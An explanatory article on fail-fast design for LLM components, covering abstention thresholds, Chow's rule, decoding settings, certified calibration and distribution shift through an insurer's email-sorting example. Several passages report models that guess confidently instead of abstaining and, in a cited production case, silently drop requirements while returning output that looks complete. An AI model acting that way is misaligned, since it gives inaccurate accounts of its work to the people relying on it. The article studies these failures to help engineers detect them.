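# Guardrail thresholds, fail-fast design and decoding settings for LLM components

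## What it means for an LLM component to fail fast

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next fragment is, picking one and adding it to the passage. Most people know LLMs as chatbots, but companies also build them into larger software. There, a model reads a message or a document and returns a label or a few lines of text, and another program acts on the result before anyone has looked at it. A model used this way, as one part of a larger system, is an LLM component.

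A component that fails fast stops and reports the problem at the first sign of a fault instead of continuing with doubtful data. An LLM component does this by giving no answer on that input, which researchers call abstention, and a fallback takes over: another model, a set of fixed rules, a person, or a notice that the request failed. The idea is about forty years old and comes from fault-tolerant computers. It applies only partly to language models, because a model that can't handle an input usually produces no fault that a program could detect. Its mistakes often look just like good answers, which is known as silent failure.

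### One email, start to finish

For example, an insurer that receives claims by email might use an LLM component to read each message and return a category (motor, home or travel) and a policy number. Other software then picks a claims team, opens a file and sends the customer an acknowledgement. Suppose a customer writes that a tree fell in a storm, crushing their car and destroying their garage door.

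Ordinary code first runs an input check, which confirms that the email contains readable text and is short enough for the model. The check may also call a guard classifier, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them, to look for instructions aimed at the component. For the model call, the code adds instructions and the three categories to the email, sends the combined text to the model, and waits up to a set limit, such as ten seconds.

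Most of the design work goes into the output check. The mechanical tests require that the reply parses, the category is on the list, and the policy number appears in both the email and the insurer's database. In the remaining test, the code compares a confidence signal, meaning any number meant to track how likely the answer is to be right, with a threshold, the value at which the system changes from answering to abstaining. If the answer passes every test, it goes on to the claims software. Otherwise, the email goes to the fallback, in this case a clerk, who reads it and sees that it contains two claims.

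Clerks cost money, so the insurer cannot send them every email. Suppose the component answers 850 out of 1,000 emails and gets 34 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of inputs it answers itself, is 85%. Its selective risk, the error rate among the inputs it answers, is 4%. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers selective risk if the confidence signal is reliable. Some of the 150 emails sent to clerks will be false positives, meaning the component had them right. The right threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs the insurer, and decision theory has a formula for calculating it.

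### How the model picks a token

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. Say the reply has reached the point where the category goes, and only three tokens have scores worth considering: "motor" with 2, "home" with 1 and "travel" with 0. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study from the building-equipment maker Trane Technologies, give it in the usual form:

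$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T=1$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores before exponentiation, so "motor" becomes much more likely than the other two tokens. Doubling the temperature halves the gaps and makes the probabilities more even.

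The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, unless other decoding settings intervene. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes the likeliest token every time, here "motor". That is also the limit as the temperature goes to zero, and since nobody can divide by zero, software commonly treats a setting of 0 as a request for greedy decoding. The remaining common settings throw out unlikely tokens, rescale what is left to add up to one, and draw from that:

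- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens. With k = 2 and $T=1$, "travel" drops out and the others rescale to 0.73 and 0.27.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach p between them. With p = 0.9, "motor" alone (0.67) is not enough, and "motor" plus "home" (0.91) is.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.2 the bar at $T=1$ is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13, which "home" clears and "travel" does not.

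At $T=1$ the three rules agree. They come apart when the temperature moves, assuming the software applies temperature first (the order varies):

| Temperature | motor / home / travel | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 / 0.12 / 0.02 | keeps 2 | keeps 2 | keeps 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.24 / 0.09 | keeps 2 | keeps 2 | keeps 2 |
| 2 | 0.51 / 0.31 / 0.19 | keeps 2 | keeps 3 | keeps 3 |

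These settings can change whether the component stops, even though they don't change the order of the tokens or add any information about the email. If the insurer uses the top token's probability after temperature scaling as its confidence signal and sets the threshold at 0.8, the storm email goes to the clerk at $T=1$ and straight through at $T=0.5$, although the raw scores are identical.

Freeman and colleagues do not consider a low temperature a remedy for hallucination, meaning fluent but false output. They point out that a low setting makes runs more repeatable but cannot repair an association that is missing or wrong in the model. Experiments are needed to determine how large temperature's effects are in practice.

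### Failing fast before language models

The post *Background on “fail fast”* (2024) traces the term to a technical report by Jim Gray, an engineer at Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. Gray cites earlier work by Schlichting for the idea of a module that either works or stops. In the report, *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Gray analyzed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. Administration and software caused most of the outages. Hardware caused very few because Tandem had built it from fail-fast modules with standby spares, and Gray proposed building software the same way. A module should work correctly or else "detect the fault, signal failure and stop operating", so it routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs.

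Fail-fast design reduces the number of spares a system needs. John von Neumann had calculated that a reliable machine made of unreliable parts would need about 20,000-fold redundancy. Gray puts the figure for modular, fail-fast hardware at two. If a broken module always stops, one spare is enough, since the system never has to work out which of two running modules is correct. An insurer with a second, better model in reserve doesn't get this benefit from a component that fails silently, because the reserve helps only if something triggers it.

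Gray also distinguishes availability, "doing the right thing within the specified response time", from reliability, "not doing the wrong thing". A component that hands every email to the clerk is perfectly reliable but has no availability.

Part of Gray's argument applies less well to LLM components. Gray conjectured that most faults left in production software are transient, so a module that resets itself and tries again will usually succeed. That is true of a model call that timed out, but not of an email that the model cannot interpret, where a second attempt at a temperature above zero may well return a different answer that is no more likely to be right.

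The magazine column *Fail Fast* (Shore, 2004) brought the phrase into everyday programming. It describes a program that reads its maximum number of connections from a configuration file. If the entry is missing, one version uses 10 without reporting the problem. When someone mistypes the entry during an upgrade, everything seems fine, but customers later run into slowdowns that can take days to explain. The other version stops at once with a message naming the missing entry and the file, and the developer fixes it in 30 seconds. The email component could have the same bug. If an output check replaces an unreadable category with "home", it will never raise an alarm, and the home team will keep receiving claims meant for other teams.

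Shore recommends a single handler at the top to catch and report failures, so that one bad item does not crash the whole program. A batch system should then move on to the next transaction. However, Shore (2005), in *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, prints a letter from Dave Kipfer, who had used products that fail too fast. When several entries were missing from a file, the user would get one failure, fix it, and immediately get the next. For the insurer, this suggests that the output check should run all its tests and then report every failure to the clerk together.

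A circuit breaker works across many requests instead of within one. Martin Fowler's article *Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains the pattern, which Michael Nygard popularised in the book *Release It*. A small wrapper around calls to a remote service counts failures. While the breaker is closed, calls go through. When the count reaches a threshold, five in Fowler's sample code, the breaker opens and immediately returns an error for every further call without calling the service. After a set interval, the breaker becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes again, but if it fails, the wait restarts. Fowler mentions refinements, such as tripping at a 50% failure rate, or after 10 timeouts but only 3 connection failures. The caller still needs a fallback for when the breaker is open, such as queuing a card payment for later or showing slightly stale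 data on a page.

A circuit breaker around the insurer's model call is worth having. It will catch an outage within a few emails, but it will not catch bad answers. In Fowler's code, any call that returns in time resets the failure count to zero, even if the model has confidently returned the wrong category. To make the breaker respond to quality, the insurer would have to give it another signal, such as the share of recent replies that failed the output check.

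In engineering generally, a fail-safe design falls into a harmless state when it breaks, like a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. Some programmers use "fail-safe" to mean nearly the reverse. The blog post *Need Robust Software?* (2015) calls failing fast the opposite of failing safe, where "safe" means that the program keeps running whatever happens. In the engineering sense, an LLM component can do both. It fails fast when it stops early, and it fails safe if what happens after the stop does no harm. Stopping can do harm, though, as when an urgent claim sits unread in the clerk's queue over a long weekend.

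Dependability engineers have long counted silent failure as failure. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure as a departure of the delivered service from correct service, whether or not anything crashes. It defines a user as another system that interacts with the one providing the service, such as the claims software that receives a wrong category.

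### Why the early stop matters in a chain

Suppose the email component is one of ten steps between the inbox and the payment, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. The probability that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Freeman and colleagues use an example of ten items at 90% each, which gives 35%. They add that the formula assumes independent errors and that LLM errors are not independent, because misreading a constraint early on makes everything that depends on it wrong.

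How much that matters depends on what the 95% measures. If it is each step's success rate when every earlier step has succeeded, the 60% figure is correct whether or not the steps are independent. If it is each step's overall success rate in the running chain, including failures caused by earlier errors, the chance that all ten steps succeed can be anywhere from 50% (no two steps ever fail in the same run) to 95% (the steps all fail together or not at all).

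This example adds a check after every step that catches four faults in five and never stops good work, though real checks do have false positives. It uses the first reading of the 95% and assumes that any fault missed by its own check leads to an undetected wrong result. The chain still finishes correctly 60% of the time, but about 32% of runs now stop with a report and 8% deliver a wrong result unannounced, compared with 40% without the checks. The checks make most of the silent failures visible without improving the model, and a run that stops at step two also skips the remaining eight steps.

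Freeman and colleagues saw silent failures in a production system that answered questions about heating and ventilation data and helped with incident response. Given prompts with many requirements, the model dropped some without warning and returned documents that looked complete. When a single call covered several analytical tasks, an early error spread into the later ones and produced "a coherent but wrong post-mortem".

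The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* argues that each layer in layered software should define its failure conditions and then fail freely, rather than hide failures by retrying. Retries multiply across layers, so three layers that each try three times can make 27 calls for one request to a service that may already be failing.

### Three reasons to stop

An LLM component can have three quite different reasons to stop, and they call for different fallbacks.

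The input may be too hard for the model. For example, a customer writes about a boat that came off its trailer on a ferry, and neither the category definitions nor the model's training makes clear which category the message belongs in. Retrying the same model is mostly wasted effort, but a stronger model might help, and a person probably will.

The request may violate a policy. The insurer may forbid sending medical records to an outside company's model, or the model provider's safety filter may reject an email that describes an assault in detail. Some interfaces return a separate code for such refusals. If the rule applies to the request itself, sending the same text to a different model bypasses the rule without fixing the problem. Rerouting is appropriate if the filter wrongly blocked a legitimate claim.

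The system may also be malfunctioning, as when a call times out, a reply breaks off halfway, or an update changes the output format. Gray and Nygard had these faults in mind, and retries and circuit breakers handle them well.

Ordinary code can detect malfunctions and often refusals, but by default it can't detect that a model lacks the competence to answer. This is partly because softmax produces probabilities that add up to one whatever the scores are. Only the differences between scores count, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, namely 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even a model with almost no preference, scoring the categories 0.2, 0.1 and 0, ends up with probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the software still draws one of them. If it draws "motor", the output is the same word that a well-founded answer would have produced. The lack of competence only makes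 the distribution less lopsided, and doesn't raise an error as a missing record would in a conventional program.

A designer should add "unclear" to the list of categories, but training tends to discourage the model from choosing it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking a hard exam. Most evaluations give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to score well learns to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a similar pressure in the later training stage that uses human ratings, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

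Better training could weaken that habit, but it would not remove the need for a stopping rule if a proof by Xu and colleagues applies as widely as they intend. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the proof as showing that no LLM can avoid hallucination on all inputs, where hallucination means any mismatch between the model and a computable true answer. Because that result covers every possible input, it gives no error rate for an insurer's inbox. The same review cites more encouraging evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. Models therefore carry some usable information about their own uncertainty, but they don't report it as an error message, so the operator has to extract it and decide what value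 is too low.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

The main US reference is a voluntary framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under Measure 2.6 of NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an operator should demonstrate that a system is safe and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". This wording closely matches the competence case. Under Map 2.2, the operator should also document those limits. In its companion playbook, NIST suggests stress-testing a system beyond its known limitations and recording the range of conditions under which it has failed safely. NIST is now revising the framework. The July 2025 White House instruction behind the revision calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which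 bears on the passage about failing safely.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it does not require a fail-safe plan. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page says providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when anomalies appear or when it is working outside predetermined boundaries. "Fail-safe" in the Act is therefore close to what programmers mean by failing fast.

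The wording of Article 15 did not change in this year's amendments, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* shows. However, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from a later date, 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An email sorter for claims probably falls outside the high-risk list, since the insurance entry there concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. For systems on the list, Article 9(8) also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The Act leaves the choice of numbers to the provider.

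## Theory: where the threshold should sit

An operator who can say how much worse an error is than a handover can calculate the threshold with a formula from early work on character recognition. The formula assumes that the operator knows how likely each answer is to be right. Operators rarely know this for a language model, so most later work is about how to fit a threshold to labelled examples and how far to trust the result.

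### Chow's rule

The rule is named after C. K. Chow. According to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer goes back to his work of 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analysed how errors trade off against rejections.

Suppose that an email filed with the wrong team costs the insurer €50 to put right, and that handing an email to the clerk costs €4. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, using it costs $(1-p) \times 50$ on average. Handing it over costs 4 whatever $p$ is. With $C_e$ for the cost of an error and $C_h$ for the cost of a handover, answering is cheaper when $(1-p)\,C_e < C_h$, or

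$$p > 1 - \frac{C_h}{C_e}$$

For the insurer, the threshold is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92. An answer with a 90% chance of being right goes to the clerk, because using it would cost €5 on average.

This assumes that the clerk is always right. If the clerk misfiles 5% of emails, each handover costs another 0.05 × 50 = €2.50 on average. The handover then costs €6.50 in total and the threshold falls to 0.87. In general, the threshold falls by the fallback's error rate. The relevant rate is the clerk's error rate on the emails the component hands over, which tend to be the difficult ones. If the clerk gets 10% of those wrong, the threshold is 0.82.

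Sometimes the component needs no threshold. With three categories, the most likely one always has a probability of at least a third, so if a handover costs more than two-thirds as much as an error, the component should answer every email.

Many operators can't put a number on how bad an error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv, discussed below, give the example of an autopilot that has to decide when to disengage. Without that number, an operator can still aim to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping the error rate below a target, or to make as few errors as possible while answering at least a given share of inputs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both aims lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system ranks inputs by their risk of error and answers those below a single cutoff. If many inputs tie at the cutoff,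 the optimal rule answers a random share of them. This can matter for a component that reports its confidence only in round numbers.

### The risk–coverage curve

Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces a curve, with coverage on one axis and selective risk on the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk–coverage trade-off and adopted the term "selective classification" for the approach.

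Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured such curves for image classifiers. One of their networks sorted small pictures into ten classes and got about 93.5% right when it had to answer every time. They fitted thresholds for six target error rates on about 5,000 pictures and tested them on another 5,000:

| Target error rate | Error rate on test pictures | Coverage on test pictures |
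|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 89.7% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |
| 6% | 5.7% | 97.8% |

Tightening the target from 6% to 5% reduced coverage by about two points, while tightening it from 2% to 1% reduced it by six. Chow found a rule for this trade-off that holds when the probabilities are exact. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates it, if errors (as a share of all inputs) are plotted against rejections, the slope of the curve equals the rejection threshold. For the insurer, emails right at the 0.92 threshold have an 8% chance of error. Sending 100 more such emails to a clerk who never errs costs €400 in the clerk's time and saves €400 by preventing 8 errors. Handing over emails that score above 0.92 costs more than it saves.

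The shape of the curve depends on the confidence score as well as on the model. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so a model with 90% accuracy could answer 90% of inputs without error. A score unrelated to correctness gives a flat line, because abstaining then discards right and wrong answers at the same rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same network on photographs from ImageNet. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the network's top softmax probability and more than 20% with a score that measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were switched off at random.

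### Good ranking, wrong numbers

Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of it impossible in practice. Suppose the insurer nevertheless compares the component's reported confidence directly with 0.92. Of 1,000 emails, 850 pass and 34 of those turn out wrong, as in the earlier example. Here is an invented breakdown of the 850:

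| Reported confidence | Emails | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.99 | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| 0.92 to 0.97 | 150 | 21 | 14% |

The rule's 8% limit applies to each email, so an overall error rate of 4% doesn't show that the threshold is high enough. Errors on the 150 emails in the last row cost €1,050. The clerk could handle those emails for €600, or €975 including the cost of errors if the clerk gets 5% wrong. The insurer should raise the threshold to 0.97, which lowers coverage to 70% and the error rate to 1.9%.

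The component in this example is badly calibrated, since a reported 0.95 means something like 0.86. But emails with higher reported confidence do contain fewer errors, and this good ranking is enough to build the rule. Franc and colleagues define a "proper" uncertainty score as one that puts inputs in the right order, whatever its numerical values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes a related point about Chow's rule, which depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, the rule treats an answer the same way whether its chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

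Good ranking doesn't determine where to set the threshold, so the insurer has to find it using emails whose correct category it knows. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, a component might be overconfident about travel claims but accurate about motor claims. *Why LLMs Need Reject Options*, a researcher's blog post, gives the same advice for image classifiers, where a single threshold can be too strict for easy classes and too lax for hard ones. Unequal costs are another reason for separate thresholds. If a wrong "travel" label cost only €20 to correct, the threshold for that category would be 0.80.

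### Fitting a threshold with a guarantee

The simplest way to fit a threshold is to take the laxest one that met the target on some labelled emails. That tends to pick a threshold that was lucky on those emails. A standard procedure allows for luck:

1. Set aside labelled emails that nobody used to train the model or to design the score. This is the calibration set. Run the component on it with the same prompt and decoding settings as in service.
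2. Write down a list of $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, count the accepted answers $n$ and the errors among them $k$.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate from $n$ and $k$.
5. Choose the laxest candidate whose bound is below the target. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

The usual bound in step 4 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate $b$ at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have only a small probability $\delta$:

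$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^{\,j} (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

With 300 accepted answers and no errors, the sum has one term, $(1-b)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives $b$ = 0.0099, so we can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. One error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. With 34 errors among 850 answers, the observed rate is 4% but the bound is about 5.3%, so an insurer can't certify that the true rate is at most 4%.

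The 95% confidence level applies to one threshold chosen in advance. Someone who tries 20 has 20 chances of finding one that looks better than it is. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried, $K$. With $K$ = 20, the bound on the error rate after 300 answers without an error doubles to about 2%. Geifman and El-Yaniv need a smaller correction because they use a binary search. On 5,000 examples it examines only 13 thresholds, so they divide $\delta$ by 13.

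Another option is fixed-sequence testing, which tests the candidates from strict to lax, each at the full $\delta$, and stops at the first failure. *COIN*, by Wang, Duan and colleagues, uses a rule of this kind for question answering, accepting a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. They argue that a correction is unnecessary because the error rate normally rises as the threshold loosens. However, a very strict threshold accepts few answers, and even 20 answers without an error give an upper bound of 14% on the error rate, so the first test can fail and stop the procedure before any threshold is accepted. In one run in *SHIFT-JEV*, by Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the strictest candidate failed, although laxer ones would have passed. The first candidate should therefore accept enough answers to have a chance of passing.

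Dong and Shinnou (2026) present a version of the procedure called CIC in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their theorem divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, but their experiments use the full $\delta$, which they justify as fixed-sequence testing. That justification requires stopping at the first failure, but their pseudocode tests every threshold and keeps the laxest that passes.

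They tested CIC on seven open models of up to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, splitting each dataset at random 100 times into calibration and test halves. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the largest model gets 16.8% of questions wrong when it answers them all. With a 5% target, CIC brought errors down to 4.4% on average, at 66% coverage. With a 10% target, errors were 9.2% and coverage was 87%. Hoeffding's looser bound cut coverage at the 5% target to 45% and left no acceptable threshold in 19 of the 100 splits. The weakest model, with a base error rate of 41%, never reached the 5% target with either bound.

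For Vicuna-13B, CIC found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits how often the procedure returns a bad threshold, counting every run that returns none as a success. When few runs return a threshold, most of them may have passed by luck. An operator who tries repeatedly to certify an ambitious target and finally gets a threshold should be suspicious of it.

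A system with a certified threshold may also have to abstain much more often. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied the corrected Clopper–Pearson bound to a system that checks quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith. The system needed to abstain on only 14% of passages to beat the best published accuracy they used for reference. With the threshold they could certify, it abstained on about 44% and was 94% accurate on the rest.

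### Conformal prediction and false discoveries

Conformal prediction instead returns a set of categories that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For each calibration email, the insurer computes one minus the probability that the component gave to the correct category. It sorts these numbers from low to high and sets a cutoff about 90% of the way up. For a new email, the set contains every category for which one minus the component's probability is below the cutoff. A natural stopping rule is to answer when the set contains exactly one category and abstain otherwise.

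That rule does not control the error rate among answered emails. Suppose 600 of 1,000 emails get a single category and are answered. The guarantee allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the right category, and all 100 could be among those 600, which would make the error rate among answered emails 17%.

Methods that limit false discoveries control the right quantity, since a false discovery here is a wrong answer that was accepted. Conformal alignment, which Wang and colleagues use as their main comparison, gives each new answer a p-value, which is small if few wrong answers in the calibration set scored as well. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of a whole batch of $m$ answers, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target, and accepts the $k$ answers with the smallest p-values. This could suit an insurer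 that clears its inbox overnight. For emails handled one at a time, a threshold computed in advance is simpler, and in Wang and colleagues' tests it also kept more of the right answers.

Conformal risk control tries to be less conservative than confidence bounds by controlling the average error directly, but its standard proof does not apply when the system can abstain. Suppose the insurer wants an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. It can add 0.95 to a score for each accepted error and subtract 0.05 for each accepted right answer, and the target is met when the average score is zero or less. The proof requires the score to move in only one direction as the threshold loosens, but each newly accepted error raises it and each newly accepted right answer lowers it. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, therefore claim control only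 in the limit of a very large calibration set. With a 15% target, they measured average error rates of 14.3% and 13.8% on two datasets, and accepted 6 to 7 percentage points more answers than a method with Hoeffding bounds.

An earlier method took the laxest threshold at which the score fell low enough. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which that method misses its target, even though the calibration data and the new data come from the same source. The paper's corrected method starts from a threshold with a proven safety margin and loosens it only a limited number of steps. Its guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. An insurer calibrates once and uses the resulting threshold,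 so a high-confidence bound on that particular threshold is usually more useful.

### Two thresholds with a gap between

Some components make a yes-or-no decision in which the two mistakes have different costs. Suppose a second model checks whether a drafted reply to a customer contains invented facts. Sending an invented fact costs €50, blocking a good reply costs €10, and a review by a clerk costs €4. If $p$ is now the probability that the reply contains an invention, sending it costs $50p$ euros on average, which is less than a review when $p$ is below 0.08. Blocking it costs $10(1-p)$ euros on average, which is less than a review when $p$ is above 0.6. The system should therefore send the reply below 0.08, block it above 0.6, and pass it to the clerk in between. If both mistakes cost the same, this policy becomes the two-sided form of Chow's rule, in which the lower threshold is as far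 from 0 as the upper one is from 1.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example in the documentation of the uncertainty-estimation library MAPIE, shows how to fit such a pair. A simulated LLM judge scores answers for hallucination. The targets, to be met with 90% confidence, are that at least 80% of "hallucinated" verdicts and 85% of "not hallucinated" verdicts are right, and that the judge abstains on at most 20% of answers. The procedure chose thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 and abstained on 7.7% of test answers. Choosing the pair that looked best on the calibration data gave 0.4 and 0.4, which means no abstention. That pair also met the target on new data, with 81.6% of "hallucinated" verdicts right, compared with 88.0% for the first pair. In this case, abstaining widened the margin but wasn't needed to meet the target.

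A system that can do more than answer or abstain needs more comparisons to choose between its options. *Why LLMs Need Reject Options* distinguishes questions the model can answer directly, questions it could answer after looking up a document, and questions it can't answer with the material available. One confidence score can't separate the last two groups, because low confidence in a direct answer doesn't show whether a document would help.

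### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new inputs resemble the calibration data. Formally, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling old and new emails together would not change their statistical properties. When that is true, thresholds carry over well. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) fitted thresholds for a target abstention rate on one random half of a dataset and applied them to the other half. The achieved rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average.

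The mix of emails an insurer receives changes over time. Suppose that 90% of accepted emails are routine, with a 1% error rate, and 10% describe storm damage, with a 20% error rate. Then 2.9% of answers are wrong. If, after a week of storms, half of the accepted emails describe storm damage, 10.5% of answers are wrong, even though the model and the threshold are unchanged.

New kinds of input can be worse than a new mix of old ones. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two grounds for rejection, ambiguity and novelty. The email about a crushed car and a broken garage door is ambiguous, and a reasonable model will spread its probability over two categories. But nothing ensures that a model will spread its probability when an email is novel, like the one about a boat on a ferry, because the input is unlike anything in its training.

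Saeed and colleagues tested certified thresholds on tasks close to the insurer's, in which a language model picks one of several listed options. They used two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and nine altered test sets, including new subjects and changed lists of options. They trained each model three times, giving 27 tests per model. The target was a 10% error rate at 90% confidence. With the top option's probability as the score, the smaller model missed the target in 15 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score, which also used the gap between the top two options and the number of options, reduced the misses to 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. If the guarantee had still applied, fewer than three misses per model would be typical, ignoring sampling noise. The conformal rule of answering when only one option remains missed the target in 14 tests with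 the smaller model and 9 with the larger.

For some tasks, no threshold would have helped. When the smaller model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, or financial tweets into 20, even the most confident 5% of its decisions were wrong 30 to 60% of the time. Larger models may well do better, since the 4-billion-parameter model was much more robust.

Studies outside language support the same conclusion. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) certified limits for alarms on robot-control models. The limits held in every certified run on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the limit on false alarms held in only 40 to 86% of runs, depending on the setting. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added clouds, blur and similar effects to the images given to geospatial models. On clean images, abstaining on the least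 confident 10% raised accuracy. As the effects grew more severe and errors became more common, the gain shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models abstaining lowered accuracy.

The insurer can recalibrate by labelling a fresh batch of emails and refitting the threshold, but a 1% error target at 95% confidence needs at least 299 accepted answers without an error. During a storm, the labels may arrive after the claims have gone out. Small batches also give unreliable results. Saeed and colleagues refitted thresholds on 160 examples for each new type of data. On their original tasks, the larger model then had an error rate of 4.7%, but the smaller one had 11.6%, above the 10% target.

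Setting separate thresholds for separate groups, such as storm emails and routine ones, protects against changes in the mix. In the example above, a threshold fitted to storm emails alone would stay valid however many arrived. But each group needs its own calibration set, and the system has to identify an input's group before the correct answer is available. Saeed and colleagues tried to automate this. They fitted one threshold on the original tasks and another on shifted data, and applied the stricter of the two to unfamiliar inputs. At the 10% target, this gave the same number of misses as the original threshold alone, 4 of the 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 for the larger. Applying the stricter threshold to every input worked best, with 3 and 2 misses, but reduced the larger model's coverage by 7 points. They noticed this only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

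Drift monitoring means checking the stream of inputs or outputs for changes. Saeed and colleagues compared the mix of predicted categories in each window of 50 decisions with its usual mix. This detected 95 to 99% of changes in the frequencies of the right answers, which monitors of confidence and of the input text had missed. Those changes did not lower accuracy in their tests, though, partly because the task was easy. The unfamiliarity of an input is also a poor guide to error. Adding a measure of it to the risk score raised the number of missed targets, because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking ones were hard. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the models' own confidence could not reveal the shift at all. The insurer can use monitoring to decide when to label new emails, but not as a substitute for labelling them.

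### Scoring that rewards guessing

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and filter its answers. Kalai and colleagues want the model itself to abstain when it should. They prove that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth gives "I don't know" partial credit at most.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

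$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The deduction is 1 point at $t$ = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (they print 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at 0.9.

This is Chow's rule in the form of an exam. Compared with sending an email to a clerk who never makes mistakes, a right answer saves the insurer €4 and a wrong one costs an extra €46. The ratio of the extra cost to the saving is 11.5, which equals $t/(1-t)$ at $t$ = 0.92.

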